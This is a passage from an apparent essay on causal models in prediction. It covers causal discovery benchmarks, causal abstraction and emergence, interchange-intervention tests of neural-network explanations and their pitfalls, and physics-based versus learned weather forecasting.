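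To choose, we can train one model on each plausible set of inputs, using the plentiful old data, and then compare the models on the new cases. If the errors of two models differ by $\Delta$, telling them apart takes a number of new cases proportional to $1/\Delta$, and Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. A few cases are therefore enough after a large shift, because the unstable models make much larger errors. In simulations of the skin cancer example, eight were usually enough. After a small shift, the unrestricted model still predicts well. Medium-sized shifts are the hardest, because the models' errors are too close to tell apart with a few cases.

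This seems to me the most useful version of the invariance argument. It uses the causal graph as a source of candidate models, and we can depart from the graph if the new data contradict it.

### Studies where causal constraints helped

*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (Pichler and Hartig, 2023) reports a simulation in which models predicted lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Models that used all three inputs predicted better on new data from the same observational study. But models restricted to smoking and diet were better at predicting the results of a randomised trial, because including lung volume had distorted the estimated effect of smoking. A trial is the kind of large shift that the theory is about, since the researchers decide who gets the treatment. Sending all pneumonia patients home would be another such shift. Nastl and Hardt themselves name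 pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may be useful.

On real data, the gains come from methods that use causal information loosely. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds new inputs by combining existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns. It first estimates a causal graph from the data, then favours combinations of likely causes, but it can still use any column. The researchers trained it on US census data from California and tested it on data from Texas and Ohio. They also trained it on 2014 data and tested it on 2018 data. Across these three tests, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. A similar program without the graph did worse than the unprocessed columns in two of the three. These results are evidence that causal hints can help, although the comparisons were mainly with other programs for constructing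 inputs.

In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) predicted six outcomes for intensive-care patients, including sepsis and kidney injury. They trained their network on patients aged up to 75 and tested it on older ones. The network selected between 17 and 27 direct causes for each outcome. Using only those causes, it mostly matched or beat invariant risk minimisation and similar methods that used all the inputs. But it did better still when it was also given all the inputs, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt.

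It is also doubtful that the selected inputs are causes. The network kept inputs that helped predict a later outcome, and effects and early symptoms can do that too. For example, it lists creatinine as a cause of kidney injury. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and doctors use it to diagnose the injury. A doctor who took the graph as a domain explanation might try to lower the creatinine instead of protecting the kidneys.

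### Where the graph comes from

Experts can draw a causal graph, as Nastl and Hardt's sources in effect did, but for many problems nobody knows enough to draw one. Causal discovery programs try to work out the graph from data. However, different graphs can produce identical data, as with the two hospitals whose records matched.

In the blood-marker example, the graph is $X \to Y \to S$. Infection and marker are correlated, but once we know how ill the patient is, knowing about the infection doesn't help us predict the marker. The same is true of $X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow S$, and of $X \leftarrow Y \to S$, where illness causes both. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and without further assumptions we can't distinguish between them using observational data, however much we have. Only $X \to Y \leftarrow S$ implies different independences, because $X$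 and $S$ are independent until we know $Y$, and then they become dependent. If two diseases both cause fever, for instance, learning that a feverish patient doesn't have one of them makes the other more likely.

Choosing the wrong graph from the class can do more harm than ignoring causes. With normally distributed noise, the equations

$$Y \leftarrow \tfrac23 S + \text{noise}, \qquad X \leftarrow \tfrac12 Y + \text{noise}$$

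can produce exactly the same data as the original ones with $a=1$. Someone who believed them would think that the marker causes the illness, and would keep $S$ and discard $X$. The resulting predictor has an error of 0.67 in training, which looks better than the true cause's error of 1. If $a$ then changes to −1, its error rises to 6, compared with 3.5 for the predictor that used both inputs.

The PC algorithm, a classic discovery method, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once we know some of the others. It then looks for patterns like the two diseases and the fever, which show the direction of some arrows, and leaves the remaining directions open.

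This relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only because of the graph's structure, not because effects happen to cancel. It would fail in the invented hospital if about 63% of asthmatics got intensive care, because asthma's harmful and protective effects would cancel and asthmatics would die exactly as often as everyone else. The algorithm would then remove the link between asthma and death. It would also find that the two become dependent once we know who got intensive care, so it would draw arrows from both to care, making death a cause of intensive care. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but with a few hundred patients, approximate cancellation has the same result.

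The PC algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. A related method, FCI, allows for them, but it leaves more arrows undecided. On Nastl and Hardt's data, PC found causes of the outcome in only four of 14 tasks, and FCI in one. PC included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year among the causes of unemployment, though it is surely a result of being unemployed.

Stronger assumptions can determine the direction of more arrows. For example, if all effects are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed, the data contain information about which way each arrow points. Experiments are more reliable. If changing the marker directly left the illness unchanged, that would rule out $S \to Y$.

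### How well programs recover known graphs

To score a discovery program, researchers need data whose true graph they know. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabCausal*, built 100 simulated scenarios from ten fields, with realistic variable names and known equations. They scored each program by F1, which combines the share of its proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it found. A program that proposes ten arrows for a ten-arrow graph and gets seven right has an F1 of 0.7.

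| Method | F1, observation only | F1, with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| GIES | 0.698 | 0.882 |
| PC | 0.649 | not applicable |
| SDCD | 0.479 | 0.780 |
| SEA | 0.471 | 0.321 |
| LiNGAM | 0.303 | not applicable |
| NOTEARS | 0.203 | not applicable |
| Random control | 0.206 | not applicable |

TabCausal is a causal foundation model. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on a huge variety of simulated datasets with known graphs, so that it can take a new table and output a probability for every possible arrow in one step. It came second to GIES on purely observational data and first when the data included interventions. Earlier models of this kind, such as SEA, often did worse than classical methods. When observational data don't determine an arrow's direction, TabCausal's prediction depends on what was common in its training simulations, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it finds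 the true graph in such cases.

Using observational data alone, even the best program gets roughly three in ten causal arrows wrong on simulated data. Real data also contain hidden confounders and mechanisms that no simulator included. These programs are accurate enough to suggest hypotheses, but too unreliable for deciding which inputs a hospital's model may use. Interventions made the biggest difference, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

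CAFE builds its graph with NOTEARS, so the low score for NOTEARS also affects how to interpret CAFE's results. When Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the graph with groups based on correlation, performance fell, by 8% on one wine-quality dataset. The graph therefore helped, but perhaps not by supplying correct causal directions, since NOTEARS did no better than a random control on Li and colleagues' scenarios.

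### Learning the variables too

All these programs start from a table whose columns are meaningful variables. A photograph has only pixels, which individually don't cause anything of interest. Causal representation learning tries to learn meaningful variables from such raw data, usually by looking for features that behave consistently across settings.

The right kind of stability depends on the causal graph, which is unknown. If a disease causes the symptoms that a model uses as features, those features should have the same distribution in every hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. If the features cause the outcome, the probability of the outcome given the features should be the same everywhere. Enforcing the wrong condition discards useful information. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents a method that uses the data to select the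 condition. It measures how badly a network's features violate each of three conditions, and mainly penalises violations of the one that comes closest to holding.

On five tests built from published causal networks, the method picked the right structure in 75% to 95% of runs. The effect on prediction is less clear. One test reversed the correlation between colour and the correct label after training. The method scored 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for invariant risk minimisation. But random guessing between the two labels would have scored 50%, so the method evidently still relied on colour.

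Behnam and Wang's method was about two to four points more accurate than plain training on three collections of ordinary images. These gains are probably overstated, because they chose the strength of the penalty using accuracy in the new settings, which nobody would know in practice. They also kept most of the network fixed. In the one case where they trained the whole network, their method scored 95.0% and plain training scored 95.1%, though there was little room left for improvement.

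Even if such methods come to predict well, their variables are lists of numbers that nobody has named. These variables may respond correctly to changes in the world and still be impossible for a doctor to interpret. A causal explanation of an image needs variables like "the mole has an irregular border", which summarise thousands of pixels.

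## Models at several scales and the links between them

A variable like "the mole has an irregular border" describes an image at a coarser level than its pixels do. Most sciences work at more than one level. A litre of gas contains about $10^{22}$ molecules, but engineers usually describe it by its temperature and pressure. A multi-scale model describes one system at two or more levels of detail and specifies how they are linked, as some models of weather and cells do. In principle, the detailed level could be used for prediction and the coarse one for explanation, provided the two levels agree.

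The detailed level would explain very little by itself. If we had equations for every collision in that litre of gas, reading one number per molecule, at one per second, would take more than 300 trillion years, and we still wouldn't have learned that heating a sealed container raises the pressure. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) calls such a model ill-suited to reasoning about temperature and pressure.

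A coarse model is easier to read, but one of its variables may lump together things that have different effects.

### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
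|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

If a treatment sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk of heart disease is 10% if HDL is high and LDL is low, and 80% if the reverse is true. Setting the total to medium therefore has no single effect on that risk, and Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous.

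The problem would not be visible in records of untreated people. Among those with a medium total, 61% have heart disease, because the harmful combination is more common. A predictor that uses only the total would give a risk of 61%, which would be correct on average for new people from the same population. But neither way of setting the total to medium results in that risk.

A randomised trial might not reveal the problem either. If everyone in the trial eats a diet that raises LDL, the trial finds a risk of 80%, and its results give no sign that another diet would have given 10%. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, this happened historically, when some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it reduced heart disease.

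Whether a coarse variable has a definite effect also depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, both medium combinations carry a 30% risk of heart disease, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, with a risk of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low, so setting the total to medium has no definite effect on that disease.

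*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) treats the relation between the total and its components as a constraint, like the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, rather than as cause and effect. This makes the source of the problem clearer, since nobody can change the total without changing at least one of the two components.

The invented pneumonia model could have the same fault. Its variable for intensive care has only two values, but intensive care might mean a ventilator for one patient and closer monitoring for another. If these have different effects, the model's risk of death "with intensive care" is an average that depends on how the hospital currently divides patients between them.

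### When two levels agree

The cholesterol example suggests a test for coarse models. Take some change to the detailed system, such as raising LDL. We can predict its coarse effect in two ways:

1. Make the change in the detailed model, run the model, and summarise the result.
2. Summarise the change itself, as "the total becomes medium", then make that change in the coarse model and run it.

The coarse model is right if both routes lead to the same prediction for every change we care about. Total cholesterol fails because the first route gives 80% for one change and 10% for another, while the second has to give the same number for both.

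Rubenstein and colleagues turned this requirement into a definition. Let $L$ be the detailed model and $H$ the coarse one. A function $\tau$ turns each detailed state into a coarse state, and a function $\omega$ turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one. Then $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$ if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big)=P_H^{do(\omega(i))}.$$

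The left side is the distribution of coarse states we get by intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening the result. The right side is the distribution we get by coarsening the intervention first and then applying it in the coarse model. The definition also requires every coarse intervention to correspond to at least one intervention we could make in the detailed model.

A sum can pass this test. Suppose an outcome is $Y \leftarrow c_1X_1+c_2X_2+U_Y$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 3, then $Y$ depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ only through their total, so a coarse model that contains only the total correctly predicts the effect of any change to that total. But if $c_2$ is −2 instead, adding one unit to the total raises $Y$ by 3 when the unit is added to $X_1$ and lowers it by 2 when the unit is added to $X_2$. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a more general result for averages of many variables.

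They also prove that exact transformations can be chained. If a model of cells is an exact transformation of a model of molecules, and a model of an organ is an exact transformation of the cell model, then the organ model is also an exact transformation of the molecular one. Under the proposal to link causal models across several scales, people could therefore check each link separately.

The definition depends on which interventions we allow. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a campaign that uses two advertisements to try to influence 99 voters, divided into three groups of 33. Everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model that keeps only each group's total vote and the winner is exact if the only interventions are to run the advertisements or not. But if someone can also persuade the third voter in private,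 that intervention has no clear counterpart in the coarse model.

### Stricter definitions and approximate ones

Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformation is too permissive, partly because a convenient probability distribution can hide differences between models. For example, a drug might save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. If the two groups are equally large, half of the patients die with or without the drug. A coarse model in which the drug does nothing would then be an exact transformation, even though the drug changes every patient's outcome.

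They also object that someone can choose $\tau$ and $\omega$ separately, and so pair interventions that have little to do with each other. They propose a series of stricter definitions that close these gaps. The strictest, constructive abstraction, sorts the detailed variables into groups that don't overlap. Each coarse variable depends only on its own group, although some detailed variables may be left over. The two models must agree under every intervention on the coarse variables, and $\omega$ has to follow from $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern expect this version to be the most useful in practice.

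Real systems rarely meet such a definition exactly, so researchers also measure how far apart the two routes are. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, write the error for one intervention as a distance $D$ between the two predictions:

$$E(i)=D\Big(P_H^{do(\omega(i))},\ \tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big)\Big).$$

Some researchers then take the worst error over all interventions, and others take the average. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a coarse model predicts an 80% risk for a medium total, and nine in ten treatments that set the total to medium do so by raising LDL. If the prediction is exact for those treatments and off by 70 percentage points for the rest, the worst error is 70 points but the average is only 7. The average is low because most of the treatments raise LDL, and it would rise if doctors used the others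 more often.

None of these definitions determines how coarse a model should be. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, suggest using the coarsest description of the cause for which every intervention still has a definite effect, perhaps allowing for small differences. The right level then depends on the outcome. To predict exactly where a penalty kick will cross the goal line, we need a very precise description of the kick. A goalkeeper who only wants to know whether to dive left or right can use a much cruder one.

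This partly answers Franklin-Hall's objection that the what-if account of explanation always favours the most detailed model. Once we fix the outcome, further detail doesn't change the answers about it. Someone still has to choose the outcome, but a person who asks for an explanation has usually done that already.

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed a way to choose the level from the system's behaviour alone. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he argues that a coarse causal model can be more informative than the detailed model beneath it, and calls this causal emergence.

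The measure is effective information. Imagine setting a system to each of its $n$ states equally often and recording the next state each time. Effective information is how much, on average, knowing the state we set tells us about what happens next:

$$EI=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\Big(P(\text{next}\mid do(s_i))\ \Big\|\ \bar P\Big).$$

Here $\bar P$ is the distribution of next states averaged over all the interventions, and $D_{KL}$ measures in bits how much one distribution differs from another.

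Take a system with four states. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with a probability of one third each, and from D it always stays in D. If we set all four states equally often, each is also the next state a quarter of the time. Setting the system to A raises the probability of three next states from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth $\log_2(4/3)\approx0.415$ bits, and the same goes for B and C. Setting it to D raises the probability of D from 1/4 to 1, which is worth 2 bits. The average is

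$$EI=\frac{3\times0.415+2}{4}\approx0.81\text{ bits}.$$

If we merge A, B and C into one state, M, the system stays in M when we set it to M and in D when we set it to D. With two equally likely interventions, each one raises the probability of its next state from 1/2 to 1, so the effective information is 1 bit, more than for the full description. In a system with 999 states that mix evenly and one that always leads back to itself, the full description's effective information falls to about 0.01 bits, while the two-state summary still has 1 bit.

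Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code, which sends a message reliably over a noisy line by ignoring differences that the noise would blur. Choosing between A, B and C doesn't change what happens next, so most of the interventions in the detailed model go toward a distinction that has no effect.

### The assumption of equal weights

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that the extra information comes from a change in the weights. As Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, points out about a similar system, setting every detailed state equally often does not amount to setting every coarse state equally often. In the four-state system, D gets a quarter of the interventions at the detailed level and half of them at the coarse level. If we use the same interventions at both levels, the advantage disappears:

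| How often we set each state | Four-state model | Two-state summary |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D: 1/4 each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A, B and C: 1/6 each; D: 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one, so knowing the detailed state can never make someone worse at predicting.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replaces effective information with a score built from two quantities. Determinism is high if each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high if different states have different successors. The entropy-based version of the score is

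$$CP=\text{determinism}+\text{specificity}-1.$$

With equal weights, this equals the effective information divided by $\log_2 n$, the maximum for $n$ states. The four-state system scores $0.81/2\approx0.41$ and its summary scores $1/1=1$.

The revision also drops the search for a single best level. Instead, it measures how much each level adds to the score along a path of successive mergers. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to every possible grouping of states, and a system with eight states has 4,140 of them. In a six-state example, the detailed model scored 0.63, one grouping scored 0.84, and another with the same number of groups scored 0.13. In a system with one source state, two states that form a cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 possible levels added anything to the score. Grouping the states into source, cycle and end added the most, and a person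 would probably choose the same grouping. So it does seem possible to identify sensible groupings from the score, at least in tiny systems whose transition probabilities are all known.

Both papers still use equal weights at each level, as does *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) when it measures coarse variables. Hoel defends this by arguing that the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb shouldn't depend on how many atoms each contains. He adds that the new score can rise even when the weights at the two levels match.

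In the four-state system, with a quarter of the interventions on each detailed state, the score rises from 0.41 for the detailed model to 0.81 for the summary. Both models carry 0.81 bits of information, so the score rises only because that figure is divided by 1 instead of 2. The summary scores higher because it contains no useless distinctions, which is good in an explanation but doesn't add any predictive power.

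Eberhardt and Lee found a different problem in the original theory. In one of their three-state systems, the first state leads to the third 20% of the time and the second does so 10% of the time. Merging the first two raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the merged model is better by the theory's measure. The merged state then leads to the third 15% of the time, which is true of neither original state. This is the same as the cholesterol problem, but it is hidden by the assumption that an intervention on the merged state produces each of the original states half of the time. Hoel's revision discards coarse models that don't match the detailed model's behaviour over time, which should exclude many mergers of this kind.

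They also found that the recommended level can depend on how often someone measures the system. In another example, the theory merges two of three states if we look one step ahead but keeps all three if we look two steps ahead. The merged model predicts its own states correctly in both cases, because the two states it combines lead to the third equally often, so only the measure's ranking of the two models changes. When choosing a level of explanation, it therefore seems safer to require the two routes to agree about an outcome someone cares about than to maximise information.

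### Explaining a network with an algorithm

Researchers can also use causal abstraction to explain neural networks, treating the network as the detailed model and a simple algorithm as the coarse one. Geiger and colleagues hold that the network implements the algorithm if the two agree under interventions. This approach suits networks better than hospitals because researchers can intervene freely on a network.

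The small network with 13 variables that Geiger and colleagues wrote as a causal model is a good illustration. It receives four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and answers yes if both checks have the same result. In the network, the first two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

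Both are zero if the first two inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. Together, the two neurons should therefore stand for the algorithm's first check. An interchange intervention tests this by moving their values from one run to another:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, so it answers yes.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 1, 0, 0, 0, whose first pair doesn't match. Record $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$.
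3. Run the base input again with these two neurons fixed at the recorded values.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The first check now fails and the second still succeeds, so the algorithm answers no.

The network also switches to no, which shows that its later layers respond to the swapped values as the algorithm requires. Reading the result of the first check from the two neurons would not show this, since a network could contain that information and never use it. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs, and the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

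Trained networks are seldom this tidy, because they can store mixtures of quantities such as frailty and severity. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the neurons' values as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between runs and convert the result back into neuron values. A widely used method, distributed alignment search, learns a map that makes the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which would be enough to separate frailty from severity.

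### Any network can match any algorithm

The definition doesn't require linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if researchers allow any reversible map. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden values, and that some setting of the hidden values can produce each possible output.

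Under these assumptions, the hidden values identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can calculate the algorithm's intermediate result from them, whether or not the network does. After a swap, the map can convert the new numbers into hidden values that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The agreement then comes from the map's computation and is not evidence of how the network works.

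Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. An untrained model can't do this, yet the interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% with non-linear maps. Small trained models that couldn't do the task also matched the algorithm.

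Philosophers had already faced a version of this problem. Geiger and colleagues describe how a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many people that a physical system doesn't implement a computation just because its states can be mapped to the computation's states, since such mappings are too easy to find. Requiring the system and the computation to agree under interventions was meant to be stricter, but this requirement isn't strict enough when the maps are unrestricted.

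The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the proof doesn't work. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always do so. Researchers who make this restriction may therefore miss real mechanisms, though if they allow every map they will find mechanisms that don't exist.

Another option is to report how complex the map had to be. The experiments partly support this, since simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as the language models' training progressed. A simple map to a trained model is therefore better evidence than a complicated one, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging the choice of maps by generalisation and prediction. On this view, an explanation of a network should help us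 predict what it will do in new situations, and a map that only reproduces an algorithm on familiar inputs may not help with this.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the maps is not a complete defence. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". One direction among its hidden values controls this choice. An added neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no connection to anything later in the model, so it can't affect any output.

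Suppose the extra neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the verb direction is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". Both phrases are singular, so the model's values are (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". A linear map can define a new coordinate running diagonally between the two directions. If we copy this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's, the man's values become (0, 1), and the model writes "the man are".

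The map has joined a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output, although this result alone might suggest that the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features with linear maps in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, without adding any neurons. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

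### Testing the tests

Méloux and colleagues asked which measures can distinguish a correct coarse explanation from a wrong one. They assembled ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. One pairs a simulation of gas particles with the gas laws, and another pairs a simulation of individual predators and prey with the standard equations for their populations. A third is a 1970s computer chip, simulated transistor by transistor and at coarser levels. The researchers also built deliberately wrong explanations for each system, then compared more than thirty measures.

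Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the right explanations from the wrong ones. Measuring how well the coarse model reproduces the system's ordinary behaviour was not enough, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

The researchers also planted six subtler faults. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected two of them. It compares only final outputs, so an explanation can score perfectly and still be wrong about the steps in between. A new measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It averages the gap between the two routes over many interventions, including some that set several variables at once. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect. Without this check, it missed two of the six faults. OpenAI's sparse circuits fell short on a similar check.

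About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the wrong explanations. Rare errors take more interventions to find, because a test has to hit a case where the explanation fails. An explanation that fails on one input in a thousand would take about 2,500 interventions to expose with 95% reliability, by the ratio Méloux and colleagues calculated for one of their systems. The number of interventions needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network, which is encouraging for large models.

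However, the measure applies only to a coarse model and a map that someone has already proposed. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, and they built the maps for all ten systems by hand. They could also intervene freely on their simulations, which doctors can't do with patients, so a coarse model of a hospital is much harder to check than one of a computer chip or a neural network.

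## Mechanistic and learned models compared in weather and cell biology

Multi-scale models are easier to check in weather and cell biology than in a hospital. Forecasters can compare every forecast with the weather that followed, and biologists can raise or lower the activity of single genes in living cells. In both fields, researchers have tested different kinds of model on the same data.

In *Integrating machine learning and multiscale modeling*, Alber, Buganza Tepole and colleagues (2019) argue that mechanistic and learned models can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Machine learning finds correlations in large datasets, but it ignores the laws of physics and can produce physically impossible results. A multiscale model of a heart computes the behaviour of the whole organ from equations for its cells and tissue. Researchers can change one mechanism in the simulation to test whether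 a correlation is causal. But such simulations are slow and have many parameters that nobody has measured. Machine learning can estimate those parameters from data and replace the slow parts with fast approximations.

A simulation tests causes well only if its equations are right and it leaves out nothing important. A detailed model of asthmatics' lungs that omitted hospital care would show asthma making pneumonia worse, and someone might then dismiss asthmatics' low death rate in the records as chance. Alber and colleagues also reviewed the idea without testing it. Weather forecasters have since built a hybrid of this kind and measured its accuracy.

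### Three kinds of weather model

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell. It uses equations for the movement of air and heat to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. The leading model of this kind belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution version, HRES, has grid cells about 9 km across.

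Many clouds are smaller than that, so the equations for air flow can't represent them. A formula called a parameterisation estimates their combined effects, such as how much heat they release, from average conditions in each column of air, such as temperature and humidity. Experts base these formulas partly on physics and partly on measurements, and tune them by hand. The formulas can't be exact, because two columns with the same averages can contain different clouds.

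If $x$ is the state of the atmosphere, a physics-based model calculates

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=D(x)+P(x),$$

where $D$ stands for the equations of large-scale motion and $P$ for the parameterisations. A learned forecaster replaces all of this with one neural network, whose weights are $w$:

$$x_{t+6\text{ hours}}=G_w(x_t).$$

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and ECMWF's AIFS are learned weather models. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as advancing the weather in steps of six or twelve hours. With six-hour steps, the program makes a ten-day forecast by running the network 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a physics-based model to observations. Although the learned models don't contain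 the physical equations, a model that does contain them helped produce their training data.

NeuralGCM, from Google, is a hybrid. It keeps $D$ and replaces only the parameterisations with a network:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=D(x)+N_w(x).$$

The network works on one vertical column of air at a time, as most parameterisations do. Earlier hybrids often became unstable because their developers trained the network separately from the equations and then inserted it. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, wrote $D$ so that the training program can calculate how a small change in any weight would alter a forecast days later. The network therefore learns while connected to the equations.

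### Ordinary forecasts

Kochkov and colleagues tested the models on 2020, a year outside the training data. For one to three days ahead, NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the smallest errors. Further ahead, forecasters need an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. NeuralGCM's ensemble beat ECMWF's on almost every variable up to 15 days ahead, using a grid eight times as coarse. *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that learned directly from satellite measurements of rain and also beat ECMWF's ensemble on medium-range rain forecasts.

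But fully learned models, which don't use the physical equations, can evidently predict ordinary weather extremely well too. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather in 2023. It beat ECMWF's ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, and its seven-day forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's forecasts for five and three-quarter days ahead. The researchers compared it with another learned model, GenCast, but not with NeuralGCM, which keeps the equations, so it isn't clear whether keeping them reduces accuracy.

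### Record-breaking weather

The usual argument for physics-based models is that the laws of physics still hold in conditions nobody has seen, while learned patterns may not. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, using cases from 2018 and 2020 in which a place was hotter, colder or windier than in the same month of any year in the training data. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately.

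GraphCast and another learned model, Fuxi, forecast ordinary temperatures better than HRES did. But HRES beat every learned model on record-breaking temperatures at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near that record.

However, HRES and the learned models were forecasting different things. The developers trained the learned models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 38°C, and tomorrow there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 32°C. The best forecast by squared error is 34.4°C, so a model trained this way would never predict a record on such a day. HRES simulates one possible outcome, and a simulation like that would predict 40°C on about 30% of such days.

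Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided this problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. One of their main measures, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|,$$

where $y$ is what happened and $X$ and $X'$ are two randomly chosen members of the ensemble. Lower is better. In the example, an ensemble with 30% of its members at 40°C and the rest at 32°C would score 1.68 on average, while the single forecast of 34.4°C would score 3.36. For records, they also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't.

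They tested two learned ensembles on temperatures over land in 2022. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a simple statistical correction for each place, because weather services usually correct the raw output before they publish a forecast. The middle columns show how much each ensemble reduced the error score three days ahead, relative to ECMWF's raw ensemble:

| Ensemble | CRPS, all temperatures | Brier score, heat records | Records hotter than every member |
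|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned models also gave more reliable probabilities. Three days ahead, records occurred about 0.95 times as often as these models forecast, compared with 1.48 times for the raw ECMWF ensemble and 0.72 times for the corrected one. The corrected ensemble forecast too many records, which partly explains why it missed so few.

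This overturns the simple version of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, at least for heat. But the correction alone achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement on records, so much of the learned models' advantage may come from fixing local biases near the ground rather than from modelling heatwave development better.

The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which had 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 had 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When they checked the forecasts against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble was better at forecasting records three days ahead. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. I would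 trust the station measurements most, because none of the learned models had trained directly on them.

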